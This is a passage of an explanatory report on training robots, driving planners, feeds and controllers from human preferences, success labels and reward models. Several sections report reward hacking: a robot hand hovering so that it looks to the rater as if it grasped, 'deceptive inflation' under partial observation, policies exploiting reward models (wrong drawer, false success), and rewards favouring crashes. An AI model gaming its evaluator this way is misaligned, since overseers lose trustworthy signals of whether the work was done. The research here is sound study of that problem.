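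Publishers and politicians could also change what they posted to suit the formula. Political parties in Europe, Taiwan and India told Facebook's researchers that the change had "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. A test that changes the ranking for a small share of users would miss most of this effect, because people who post have little reason to adapt to a feed that few users see.

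Most of this evidence consists of leaked memos and complaints from people with a stake in the outcome. BuzzFeed's business, for example, depended on Facebook traffic. The evidence therefore cannot establish how much hostility the weights caused. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN Business that the change was no "sea change" and that the company had tested several versions, although according to an internal note, the first took just over a month to build. Facebook later reduced the value of an angry reaction to zero, and engagement did not fall, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. As with Kuaishou's content farms, the company could remove something harmful from the reward without apparently reducing engagement.

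### Auditing Twitter and X

Outside researchers measured the gap between engagement and stated preferences more directly on Twitter. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order and were not assigned to use either feed for any length of time.

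Users judged the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking to be angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. They also found them more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and felt worse about that side after reading them. They did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked for them. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, so users' revealed preferences conflicted with their stated ones.

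Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. A platform that switched its reward from clicks to survey answers might therefore replace one social harm with another. The audit covers reactions to about twenty tweets per sitting, so it does not show how using any of the feeds for months would affect people.

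The pattern continued after Twitter became X. *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, describes a study of 715 American users by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. X's algorithm tended to recommend posts that conflicted with a user's own values, and such posts drew replies. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, explained that the algorithm learns from these relatively rare but intense reactions. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger for Democrats. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the platform had since cut recommendations of such posts by a factor of ten, which is his figure rather than the researchers'.

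In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose the values used to rank their own X feeds. In blind comparisons, participants could distinguish the re-ranked feed from the engagement-based one, though less easily when they had combined several values. Their choices therefore had a noticeable effect, which is a lower bar than making people better off.

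According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 percent of Americans prefer a chronological feed and 26 percent an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 44 percent prefer the algorithmic feed and 38 percent the chronological one. Algorithmic feeds may suit heavy users better, or people who dislike these feeds may have already cut back. Either way, heavy users produce far more clicks and viewing time per person, so a model trained on engagement learns disproportionately from the group that most likes algorithmic feeds.

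## What do robots learn from comparisons, corrections and success labels?

Asking people directly avoids some of the problems of engagement data, but people can only judge what they can see. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used a person's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the rater to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

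### When the evaluator sees only part of the scene

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns in such cases. Their evaluator cares about what really happened, a trajectory $\tau$ with true value $G(\tau)$, but sees only an observation $O(\tau)$, such as a camera image. The evaluator holds a belief $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$, the probability that the image came from trajectory $\tau'$, and judges the image by its average value under that belief:

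$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid O(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau')$$

Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ (apart from a constant) instead of $G$. The policy then learns to produce images that look valuable.

Suppose a real grasp scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A robot hand that tries to grasp succeeds 60 percent of the time, and its misses are obvious. A hand that hovers never grasps anything, but its image always looks like a grasp. If the rater thinks such images have an 80 percent chance of being genuine, trying scores $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ on average and hovering scores 0.8. If a more sceptical rater puts the chance at 30 percent, the scores fall to 0.18 and 0.3, so hovering still scores higher.

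Lang and colleagues prove a general version for observations without random noise. If one policy is best by $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $G$, and another is best by $G$ but not by $G_{\text{obs}}$, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better than the truly best one and the evaluator overestimates it more. In the example, hovering raises the average overestimate from 0 to 0.8. In *overjustification*, the policy gives up true value so that the evaluator underestimates it less. Lang's blog post *When Your AIs Deceive You* illustrates this with a child who vacuums whichever room the parents are in. The parents see more of the work, but the house gets no cleaner and they have to put up with the noise. Neither fault requires intent to deceive, and both can arise with DPO.

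The proof assumes that the evaluator doesn't know which policy produced an image. Someone who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled. Engineers could instead build the evaluator's beliefs into the training, which led to the best policy in three of four small simulated tests. But this cannot solve the hovering-hand problem, where a real grasp and a fake one produce the same image and comparisons reveal only an average of their values. The white lines worked because they made the two images different.

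### Learning from takeovers

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, such as OpenVLA or π0.5, turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it to imitate demonstrations in which people steer a robot by remote control. A VLA trained only by imitation is fragile, because small errors can lead it into situations that no demonstration covered.

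An operator who takes over at such moments shows the robot how to recover. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) labels the operator's corrections as desirable and the robot's last ten actions before the takeover as undesirable. It then trains on these labels with a version of KTO, the method for unpaired examples.

Xia and colleagues' main change to KTO is to weight each example using the physical distance between the predicted and recorded movements. If OpenVLA picks the interval next to the right one, the robot makes almost the right movement, but a loss based on probabilities treats this like any other wrong choice. With the distance-based weights, a correction counts more if the robot's prediction is still far from it, and a failed action counts more if the prediction is still close to it.

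In simulation, the team collected 50 supervised attempts for each of four tasks. The team's method raised average success from 40.5 to 48.0 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for ordinary KTO and 39.0 percent for imitating the corrections. DPO lowered success to 37.0 percent. The rejected actions in DPO's training data were the model's actions with random noise added, so it never trained on the robot's real mistakes.

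A real robot had to fit a square piece onto a stick, and its success rate rose from 65 to 85 percent after 20 supervised attempts. Each method had only 20 test trials, so the difference was four successes and could be chance. The improvement also appeared when the team moved the stick, changed the tablecloth or used a stick of another colour. Over all four conditions, successes rose from 25 to 45 out of 80, which would be hard to explain by chance.

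The labels still depend on a guess about when the mistake happened. At the 20 actions per second used in the real robot's demonstrations, ten actions cover half a second. If the robot gripped the piece badly three seconds before the operator stepped in, the grip falls outside the ten-action window, and the algorithm gives it the same label as an expert's action.

Xu and colleagues tested their stage-level preference training only in simulation. On one set of tasks, it raised OpenVLA's success by about 10 points over imitation alone, to 52 percent, and reinforcement learning in the simulator then raised it to 98.0 percent. Going straight from imitation to reinforcement learning reached 94.6 percent, so the preference step added 3.4 points to the final success rate. With π0.5 it added 7 points. The method would be harder to use on a real robot because its rules depend on the positions of the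 gripper and the objects, which a simulator provides exactly but a real robot has to estimate.

### How π\*0.6 learns from its own attempts

The most substantial tests on real robots come from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections in a method called RECAP, which uses neither preference pairs nor DPO.

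After each attempt, a success label determines the reward. Each step has a reward of −1, a successful ending adds nothing, and a failed ending adds a large penalty. A second network, the *value function* $V$, takes the camera images and the instruction as input and predicts the remaining reward. In an attempt that is going well, the prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left.

The value function makes it possible to judge individual actions. The advantage of the action at step $t$ is

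$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $N$ is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function expects a shirt to take another 1,000 steps. If it expects 930 a second later, the advantage is $-50 - 930 + 1000 = 20$, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If the shirt slips and the estimate rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150.

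The program then adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. The team usually sets the threshold so that about 40 percent of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive. Human corrections always count as positive. The model learns to imitate all the recorded movements, good and bad, with these labels in its input. When the robot works, its input always includes "Advantage: positive".

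Suppose the robot picks up a shirt by the collar in 30 percent of the data and by the hem in 70 percent. If half of the collar grips and a fifth of the hem grips are labeled positive, the collar accounts for $0.15/(0.15+0.14)$, or about 52 percent, of the positive examples. Asking for a positive action therefore raises collar grips from 30 to about 52 percent. The method needs only the model's usual imitation loss, so it doesn't have to calculate probabilities, which is difficult for flow-matching models.

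A yes-or-no label, like a pair labelled by arrival time, doesn't record the size of the difference. A quick tug that usually saves a little time but occasionally tears the box would therefore usually be labelled positive. The theory behind the method guarantees an improvement when the advantages are exact, but these estimates include the robot's luck during that second.

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with an earlier version that had trained on demonstrations of the task but had not yet practised.

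| Task on real robots | What counted as success | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | About 50% more items per hour; success was already high |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | More than twice as many per hour, about half the failures |
| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as a spill | More than twice as many per hour, about half the failures |
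| Cardboard boxes | Folded, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | About twice as many per hour |

The final success rate was around 90 percent or higher on everything except the varied laundry. For the boxes, each of two practice rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. Output fell after the first round before it doubled. The T-shirt robots practised without corrections, making 300 attempts per round.

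The final model was also trained on more data than the model it was compared with, which could explain part of the gain. But on the T-shirt task, the team gave the same data to two established reinforcement learning methods, and neither improved much on the starting model. So the way RECAP uses the data seems to matter, at least on this task.

In another test, the team counted a folded shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up. They laid out the shirt in a position from which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. Success labels can therefore teach a robot a fairly specific preference, if the definition of success includes it.

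The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight, and had robots fold laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours and assemble boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs show that the robots can keep working outside short trials, but the company did not run another system for comparison.

### A humanoid in a replica shop

Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, adapted RECAP for a humanoid robot that moves bags of chips from a trolley to a shelf, and tested it in a replica of a supermarket. They used a different VLA, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, and had far less data, with 81 demonstrations and 116 autonomous attempts, 75 of which failed.

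| Policy | Successful attempts out of 50 | Seconds per successful bag | Most bags in a row without a manual reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 16 | 24.3 | 4 |
| After one round of practice | 21 | 22.4 | 1 |
| After two rounds | 11 | 21.1 | 1 |

The first round's improvement from 32 to 42 percent could easily be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence intervals (21 to 46 percent and 29 to 56 percent) overlap widely. Careful preparation of the demonstrations and controls made a much clearer difference. A simple version trained on the same demonstrations never succeeded in 50 attempts. Sala Sisó and colleagues suspect that success fell in the second round because the robot's own attempts had begun to outweigh the demonstrations, which covered a wider range of good behaviour.

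The last column points to a fault in the reward. The value function gave its highest score when a bag was on the shelf. It therefore scored turning back towards the trolley as a loss of progress, so these movements got negative labels and the robot learned to stop after one bag. The researchers had to command it back to its starting position. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is an error of scope, because the reward covered one bag while the shop needed a full shelf. The success rate also counted single bags, so it could not reveal the problem.

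### What remains of preference?

In RECAP, human raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality instead of comparing two attempts, and the team combines their answers into one success label. People express their preferences through their choice of measures, time limit and penalty for failure. For example, if a failure counts as 2,000 steps worse than a success, a faster movement that raises the risk of failure by one percentage point is worthwhile if it saves more than 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. A café owner might accept that trade-off if failure means a spilled coffee, but not if it means a broken machine.

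Other robotics research uses the word "preference" even when nobody has judged the robot's actions. In *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) draw the correct path of movement on a camera image and use the movement recorded with that image as the chosen output. The rejected output is a movement recorded with a different image, and it may have been a good movement in its own scene. DPO on these pairs, followed by further imitation training, makes the model's actions depend more on the camera image. The training raised OpenVLA's average success rate by 3.15 percentage points on a simulated benchmark.

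*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to supply preference labels for simulated robots. The model learns from scripted runs that finish a task, runs that stop halfway and runs of random movements, with the more complete run always ranked higher. Its labels therefore reflect progress through a script, and cannot distinguish a graceful finish from a clumsy one unless the script does.

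Success labels have the same limitation. RECAP gives two successful espresso attempts of equal length the same total reward, even if one robot sets the cup down gently and the other bangs it on the counter, strains a joint or swings an arm close to someone's hand. The definition of success can rule out visible accidents, as it did for spills in the espresso test and collisions in the retail test. But a near miss causes no collision, and wear may not show for months. The π\*0.6 robot observes camera images and the positions of its joints and grippers but doesn't measure force directly, so its value function can't reliably penalize a hard grip that does no visible damage.

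The reward for speed could make these omissions more serious, because a faster arm generally hits harder. Amin and colleagues found that amplifying the preference for positive actions too strongly when the robot runs can make its movements too aggressive, so they used only moderate settings. People comparing videos would catch some near misses and rough handling, but they would miss most differences in force and wear, which a camera hardly shows. A policy trained on their comparisons would face the same incentive as the hovering hand. Safety constraints during training can cover some of these concerns if engineers can measure them.

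### Reward hacking in robot fine-tuning

Labelling every attempt takes people's time, so developers increasingly use reward models that score each attempt from camera images and the instruction. These models can be unreliable even before a policy learns to exploit them. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction can make a reward model give contradictory scores to the same attempt.

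Training can make such errors much more common. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task with rewards from a vision-language model, which often signalled success before the robot had finished. As training continued, the policy collected more of this false reward but never completed the task. Checking the true success rate would reveal this failure at once.

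*CriticHack* (2026) documents a case that such a check would miss. The researchers used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open a particular drawer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Robometer scored successes higher than failures, so it would have passed the usual tests. The effect also appeared with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and on a physical robot.

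The cause was how Robometer scored different failures. Most failed attempts made little progress and got low scores, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher. Suppose the robot initially opens the right drawer in 20 percent of attempts, opens the wrong one in 20 percent and gets stuck in 60 percent, and the reward model gives these outcomes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. Under the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$, the best policy opens the right drawer 32 percent of the time and the wrong one 26 percent, and gets stuck less often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong drawer falls to 12 percent, because a smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to the right drawer's higher score. But this calculation assumes the robot can replace any failure with a success, which may not be true if it has trouble telling the drawers apart.

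A better camera angle would probably not have prevented the wrong-drawer failures, since it is easy to see when the robot opens a different drawer. With the simulator's own task-completion signal as the reward, success rose without an increase in these failures. A real kitchen has no such signal unless someone installs a sensor on the right drawer or checks each attempt.

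## How are vehicles and machine controllers tuned to human judgement?

The planning software in an automated car repeatedly produces a path, a list of planned positions for the car over the next few seconds. Engineers used to write the rules for choosing that path by hand. In 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* (2025), a Dr. Lang of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto describes this work as fixing one problem only to have another appear. The company then trained its planner to imitate recorded human driving, but found that this also had limits.

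### Close to the human path but unsafe

Imitation training usually rewards a planner for staying close to a human driver's path. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *DriveDPO* why a path close to the human's can still be dangerous. During overtaking, a slight sideways error can put the car into another vehicle. In emergency braking, the direction of the error matters. Suppose a human driver stops two metres behind a lorry. A planned path that stops three metres before that point and one that stops three metres past it both have a squared error of nine, but the second hits the lorry.

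DriveDPO's planner chooses among 8,192 standard paths, which the team derived from human drives. It gives each path a probability, so DPO needs no stand-in for the likelihood. A simulator called NAVSIM scores each path over four seconds:

$$S = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, EP how much progress it makes, TTC whether it keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision, and C how comfortable the ride is. Each lies between 0 and 1. The first two multiply everything else, so a path that leaves the drivable area scores zero regardless of the other terms.

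The planner first learns to match a target that combines this score with closeness to the human path. With the team's weights, the target probability of path $a$ is proportional to

$$e^{-0.1\,d(a)} \times S(a)$$

where $d(a)$ is the distance from the human path. One extra unit of distance lowers the target by about 10 percent, as much as a fall in the score from 1 to 0.9.

In the next stage, DPO, the program samples 1,024 paths from the planner and takes the one with the highest target probability as the chosen output. The rejected output is the path closest to the human one among those that score below 0.3. The rejected path is therefore one that imitation alone would have treated as nearly right.

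On the NAVSIM test, which is scored out of 100, imitation alone reached 82.5, the combined target 88.8 and DPO 90.0. Human drivers' paths score 94.8. When the team instead rejected the path with the lowest target probability, DPO reached only 89.3, so more than half of its 1.2-point gain over the combined target came from the choice of rejected paths. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised another planner's score from 88.3 to 89.6 using unpaired labels and further training on the scores.

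No person judged any of DriveDPO's pairs, and the score used to label them was also used to measure the improvement. Other traffic in NAVSIM does not react to the car. On Bench2Drive, a simulated test in which the planner's actions affect what happens next, DriveDPO completed 30.6 percent of routes without a violation. An older system completed 30.0 percent, a difference of one or two routes out of 220. Shang and colleagues did not report how much DPO contributed to the Bench2Drive result.

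### Rewards that prefer a crash

A reward function can penalise collisions but set the penalty far too low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. It compared the scores for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and for staying parked. This was possible for nine of the reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher.

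A car that crashes can score higher than one that stays parked if the reward for progress outweighs the collision penalty. Suppose a complete trip earns 100 points for progress and a collision costs 30. A car that crashes halfway gets $50 - 30 = 20$ points, and a parked car gets none.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how many crashes each reward would tolerate. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

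$$p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}) = G(\text{parked})$$

where $G$ is the total reward. If the collision penalty in the example rises to 150 points, a crash scores −100 and the two sides are equal at $p = 0.5$. With trips of ten kilometres, the reward would accept one crash every 15 kilometres. To demand 500,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be five million points.

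Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could have passed while crashing 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 does. The estimate is rough, and one of the rewards came from a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

Lenient penalties have a practical use, because a car that still drives badly may learn from a severe penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a good policy or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. Preference training usually begins with a planner that already imitates people competently, so its designers have less need for leniency.

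In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also encouraged habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of measuring results. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

Knox and colleagues offer eight checks for finding such faults. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but described at least one of the checks, whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, as impractical to do by hand.

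The NAVSIM score passes the parking test. A car that stands still on an open road earns nothing for progress but can earn full marks for everything else, which gives $7/12$, or 0.58, while a car that causes a collision with another vehicle gets zero. Averaged over many scenes, however, the score is lenient on crashes. A planner that drove perfectly in 58 percent of scenes and crashed in the other 42 percent would score the same as one that never moved. DriveDPO's pairs avoid part of this problem because a crash can be the rejected output, whereas a stationary path scores too high to be rejected, and the loss uses only which path was preferred.

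### Aggressive driving on request

Safety scores don't determine how assertively a car should drive. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that imitation learning blends many drivers' styles and mostly reproduces the most common behaviour. The team, which includes engineers from Li Auto, built TrajHF to adjust a diffusion planner to one style, which in their tests was "aggressive".

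Most driving shows little about style, so the team needed scenes in which style matters, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. Searching for these by hand was inefficient, so the team sorted driver takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used the classes to find similar scenes. A program then marked the moments when the driver changed speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. The finished dataset has 4,489 clips of driving in the aggressive style.

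For each scene, TrajHF's planner generates eight paths and GRPO compares their rewards. The reward is the negative distance from the path in the dataset, with the average distance and the distance at the endpoint weighted equally. TrajHF still learns by imitation, though from a more carefully selected group of drivers, because nobody compares the planner's paths during training and no reward model predicts which path a person would choose.

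This reward has the same weakness as imitation. Li and colleagues themselves point out that distance is a poor measure of style. If a vehicle overtakes a cyclist just as the human driver did, but a little more slowly, its path can still lie far from the human path.

Five professional annotators therefore compared paths from 199 clips in which the original planner had strayed from the requested style, without knowing which planner had produced which path. They judged TrajHF's path at least as good as the original planner's in 75 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for ordinary supervised training on the same data. Both figures include ties, so neither shows how often the annotators preferred the tuned planner.

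Training also made the planner's paths more consistent, leaving fewer alternatives. On the aggressive test clips, the paths were on average 25 percent closer to the human path, but the closest path in each set was 13 percent further away.

These results do not measure safety. The annotators judged whether a path fitted the requested style, not whether they would want to sit in the car. TrajHF's score of 94.0 on NAVSIM comes from a separate test of the planner without Li Auto's data, so it does not show that the aggressive version is safe. In one published example, the original planner stays behind vulnerable road users (a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists), while the tuned planner crosses into the opposite lane to pass them.

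### Comparisons from a vision-language model

Human judgements of driving are expensive, and a model that understands images might supply them instead. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini receives camera images from the past four seconds, the car's speed, the route instruction and twelve maps, each showing one of the planner's candidate paths. Following a fixed list of questions, it describes the scene, identifies hazards, predicts what other road users will do and picks a path. DPO then trains the planner to prefer that path to each of the other eleven.

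The team tested the result offline on 479 recorded scenes. For each scene, human raters had scored three paths from 0 to 10, and a planned path's score depends on which of these it matches. A second measure is the planned path's average distance over five seconds from the path the raters liked best, which is not necessarily the one the recorded car took.

| Training | Human-rated score (higher is better) | Distance from top-rated path, metres |
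|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 | 3.11 or 3.20 (both published) |
| DPO on model-made pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of top-rated paths | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation plus DPO on human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation plus DPO on model-made pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

The planner scored better with model-made pairs than with human pairs, 8.16 against 8.01, although its paths lay further from the raters' favourite. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini provided more varied examples of what to avoid. But each scene had up to eleven model-made pairs and only three human ones, so the advantage may have come from the number of pairs rather than the quality of the judgements.

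The difference in information is smaller than the difference in the number of pairs. All eleven pairs follow from a single choice among twelve paths, which has twelve possible results, while the three human pairs follow from a ranking of three paths, which has six. It may matter more that the model-made pairs contain the planner's own paths, including mistakes it is likely to make, while raters scored paths that this planner might rarely produce. The team did not report a fair test, which would give people the same twelve paths or limit Gemini to three pairs per scene.

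When used as a judge, Gemini barely improved on the planner. Its picks scored 7.30 on average, compared with 7.23 for the paths the planner gave the highest probability. Xu and colleagues explain that the score stops rising once a path is close enough to a rated one to count as a match. Measured by distance, Gemini's picks were 8 percent better.

People also contributed more to the best planner than the comparison of pairs suggests. Imitating the top-rated human paths accounts for 0.55 points of the total gain of 0.87. Without that step, the model-made pairs added only 0.15 points and moved the planner further from the raters' favourite path. The distance gap between the last two rows of the table is easier to explain, because training on the human pairs rewards the same path that the team measures distance from.

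Engineers use Gemini only when preparing the training data, so the car does not have to wait for a large model to respond. That would make the method practical for a vehicle, but the tests included no driving.

### What carmakers disclose

Li Auto provides the clearest first-hand statement that a system in customers' cars is trained with reinforcement learning. Its *2025 Interim Report* (2025) describes VLA Driver, a vision-language-action model that trains by reinforcement learning in simulated environments. The company began delivering the Li i8, which has VLA Driver, on 20 August 2025. It then announced that a software update in September would bring VLA Driver to all users of its more advanced assistance system (Li Auto, 2025). NVIDIA's *VLA* (2025), the summary of a talk by Li Auto's head of autonomous driving research, reports that the previous system is in more than 400,000 cars and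 learned from human driving data.

In its account of VLA Driver's training, Li Auto does not disclose the reward, mention human feedback or give results from the road. TrajHF shows that Li Auto's engineers have worked on preference training, but not that the company sells cars with models trained this way. Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that a successor, MACH VLA, is in production cars, but does not describe rewards or preference data.

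Motional, a developer of driverless taxis, describes using human judgement to measure comfort. Better training data improved its comfort metrics by nearly 50 percent, as measured by a combination of people's subjective feedback and automatic assessments. The company also trains with reinforcement learning and self-play, in which copies of a system practise against each other, but it does not say that people's comfort ratings are used in the reward.

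Li Auto's customers have to supervise their cars, but the steering and braking are still operational decisions because no driver approves each movement in advance. The public evidence shows only that at least one carmaker has deployed a driving model trained by reinforcement learning. Neither company has said that it trained one on preference pairs.

### Controllers with a few settings

A driving planner has millions of parameters, too many to tune by hand, but many machines have only a few that matter, such as the length of a robot's step or the temperature of a room, so their users can try out the settings directly.

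In these trials, *preferential Bayesian optimization* has a person try two settings and say which is better, then uses a statistical model of the answers so far to propose the next setting. The model is often a Gaussian process, which estimates every setting's value and the uncertainty of each estimate. It assumes that similar settings have similar values, so one comparison also informs the estimates for neighbouring settings. A formula like Bradley-Terry links the values to the answers, with an added constant that allows for inconsistent answers. The larger the constant, the weaker the evidence from a single comparison.

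Choosing the next setting to try means balancing settings that look good against settings whose value is still uncertain. One common rule, Thompson sampling, draws a random set of values that fits the answers so far and tries the setting with the highest value in that draw. Suppose the model estimates the value of a short step at 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that of a long step at 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two estimates are independent, the long step has about a 35 percent chance of being better, so the rule would try it about a third of the time despite its lower estimate.

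In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to Atalante, a motorised frame that moves its wearer's legs. Wearers tell the algorithm, CoSpar, which of two gaits felt better, and can also suggest changes, such as longer steps. Three people without a disability first used it to find a comfortable step length. After 20 trials each, CoSpar had found similar but distinct lengths for the three. The participants then ranked three gaits without knowing the settings. The researchers concluded that CoSpar consistently found gaits that the wearers preferred.

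A follow-up study by the same group tuned six features of the gait, including step height and pelvis tilt, for six participants, also without disabilities. Ten values for each feature would give a million combinations, so the algorithm searched along one line through the space of combinations at a time. Participants' preferences tended to correlate with how dynamic a gait was, though individuals differed in what they valued.

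These tests used real hardware, and the people who gave the feedback felt every setting. But both groups were small, and people with paralysed legs, the main intended users of such devices, may feel and value different things.

The same approach can tune industrial controllers. A *model predictive controller* uses a model of the machine to plan the next few seconds or minutes, carries out the first step, then plans again. Its settings include how far ahead it plans and how heavily it penalises abrupt movements. An experienced engineer can judge these settings by comparing two test runs.

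*Global optimization based on active preference learning with radial basis functions* (Bemporad and Piga, 2021) introduces GLISp, a computationally lighter alternative to the Gaussian process for learning from preferences. GLISp places a smooth bump at each setting already tried and adjusts the bumps' heights so that the resulting surface agrees with the recorded preferences, if possible. It then selects a new setting that scores highly on the surface or lies far from earlier trials, and the person compares it with the best one so far.

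In *Preference-based MPC calibration* (2020), Zhu, Bemporad and Piga used GLISp to tune predictive controllers for a simulated chemical reactor and a simulated automated car. The procedure came close to the best performance within a limited number of experiments. Because the car's controller has a small set of understandable settings, unlike a neural planner, an engineer who dislikes the result can see which weight changed and put it back.

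The question can be even simpler in buildings. Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning personalized thermal preferences via Bayesian active learning with unimodality constraints*, ask an occupant whether they would prefer the room warmer, cooler or as it is. They treat the answer as the slope of a curve of the person's comfort against temperature. "Warmer" at 21 degrees implies that comfort is rising there, and "cooler" at 24 degrees implies that it is falling. If the curve has a single peak, as the researchers assume, the best temperature lies between the two.

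If a person's answers were perfectly consistent, the program could keep halving the interval. Real answers vary with clothing and activity, so the program combines them using a Gaussian process, which it also uses to choose the next temperature to ask about. The researchers found that this took far fewer answers than other methods. The occupant also doesn't need to remember how an earlier temperature felt, as they would when comparing two settings.

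### Who bears the risk of a bad choice?

An exoskeleton wearer who dislikes a longer step can say so after one trial, and the next trial uses another setting. The wearer feels the result and bears the risk of stumbling. This feedback still misses some harms, such as joint strain that becomes painful only after months.

People who rate driving clips see a few seconds of road and a proposed path, and they face no consequences if that path would have led to a crash. In one of VL-DPO's examples, a pedestrian has almost finished crossing the road illegally. The original planner produces a cautious path and the tuned planner a quicker one, which Xu and colleagues present as more human-like. The quicker path may well be better, but neither Gemini nor a human rater would be in danger if the pedestrian stepped back.

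This difference also limits which methods engineers can use. Preferential Bayesian optimization has to try settings whose quality is uncertain, which is reasonable when a poor setting causes a moment's discomfort but not when it could kill somebody on a public road. Driving teams therefore rely on recordings and simulators, so the judgements come from people or programs that were not exposed to the result.

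A driver who takes over from an assistance system is more like the exoskeleton wearer, because the driver is also in danger and can end the manoeuvre. A cyclist being overtaken by an aggressive car is in danger too but cannot take over, and the carmaker's duty to that cyclist does not depend on the driving style the driver prefers.

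## What can preferences add to a forecast that events will check?

Sales forecasts are easier to judge than driving paths, because a person who compares two paths never finds out how the rejected one would have ended. If one forecaster expects a shop to sell 100 kettles next week and another expects 120, the sales records will show who was closer, although empty shelves can hide demand and a large order can help cause the sales it was meant to cover. Engineers usually train forecasting models directly on those records, so a preference stage is only useful if it adds something the records lack.

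### Expert pairs at JD.com

*TimeHF* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting model that JD.com deployed in December 2024 to automate the replenishment of over 20,000 products. The model first learns general patterns from 210 billion data points, most of them JD.com's own sales. Supervised training then adapts it to particular kinds of product, such as bestsellers and seasonal goods. In a third stage, called timeseries policy optimization (TPO), it learns from pairs of forecasts for the same product, one marked good and the other bad.

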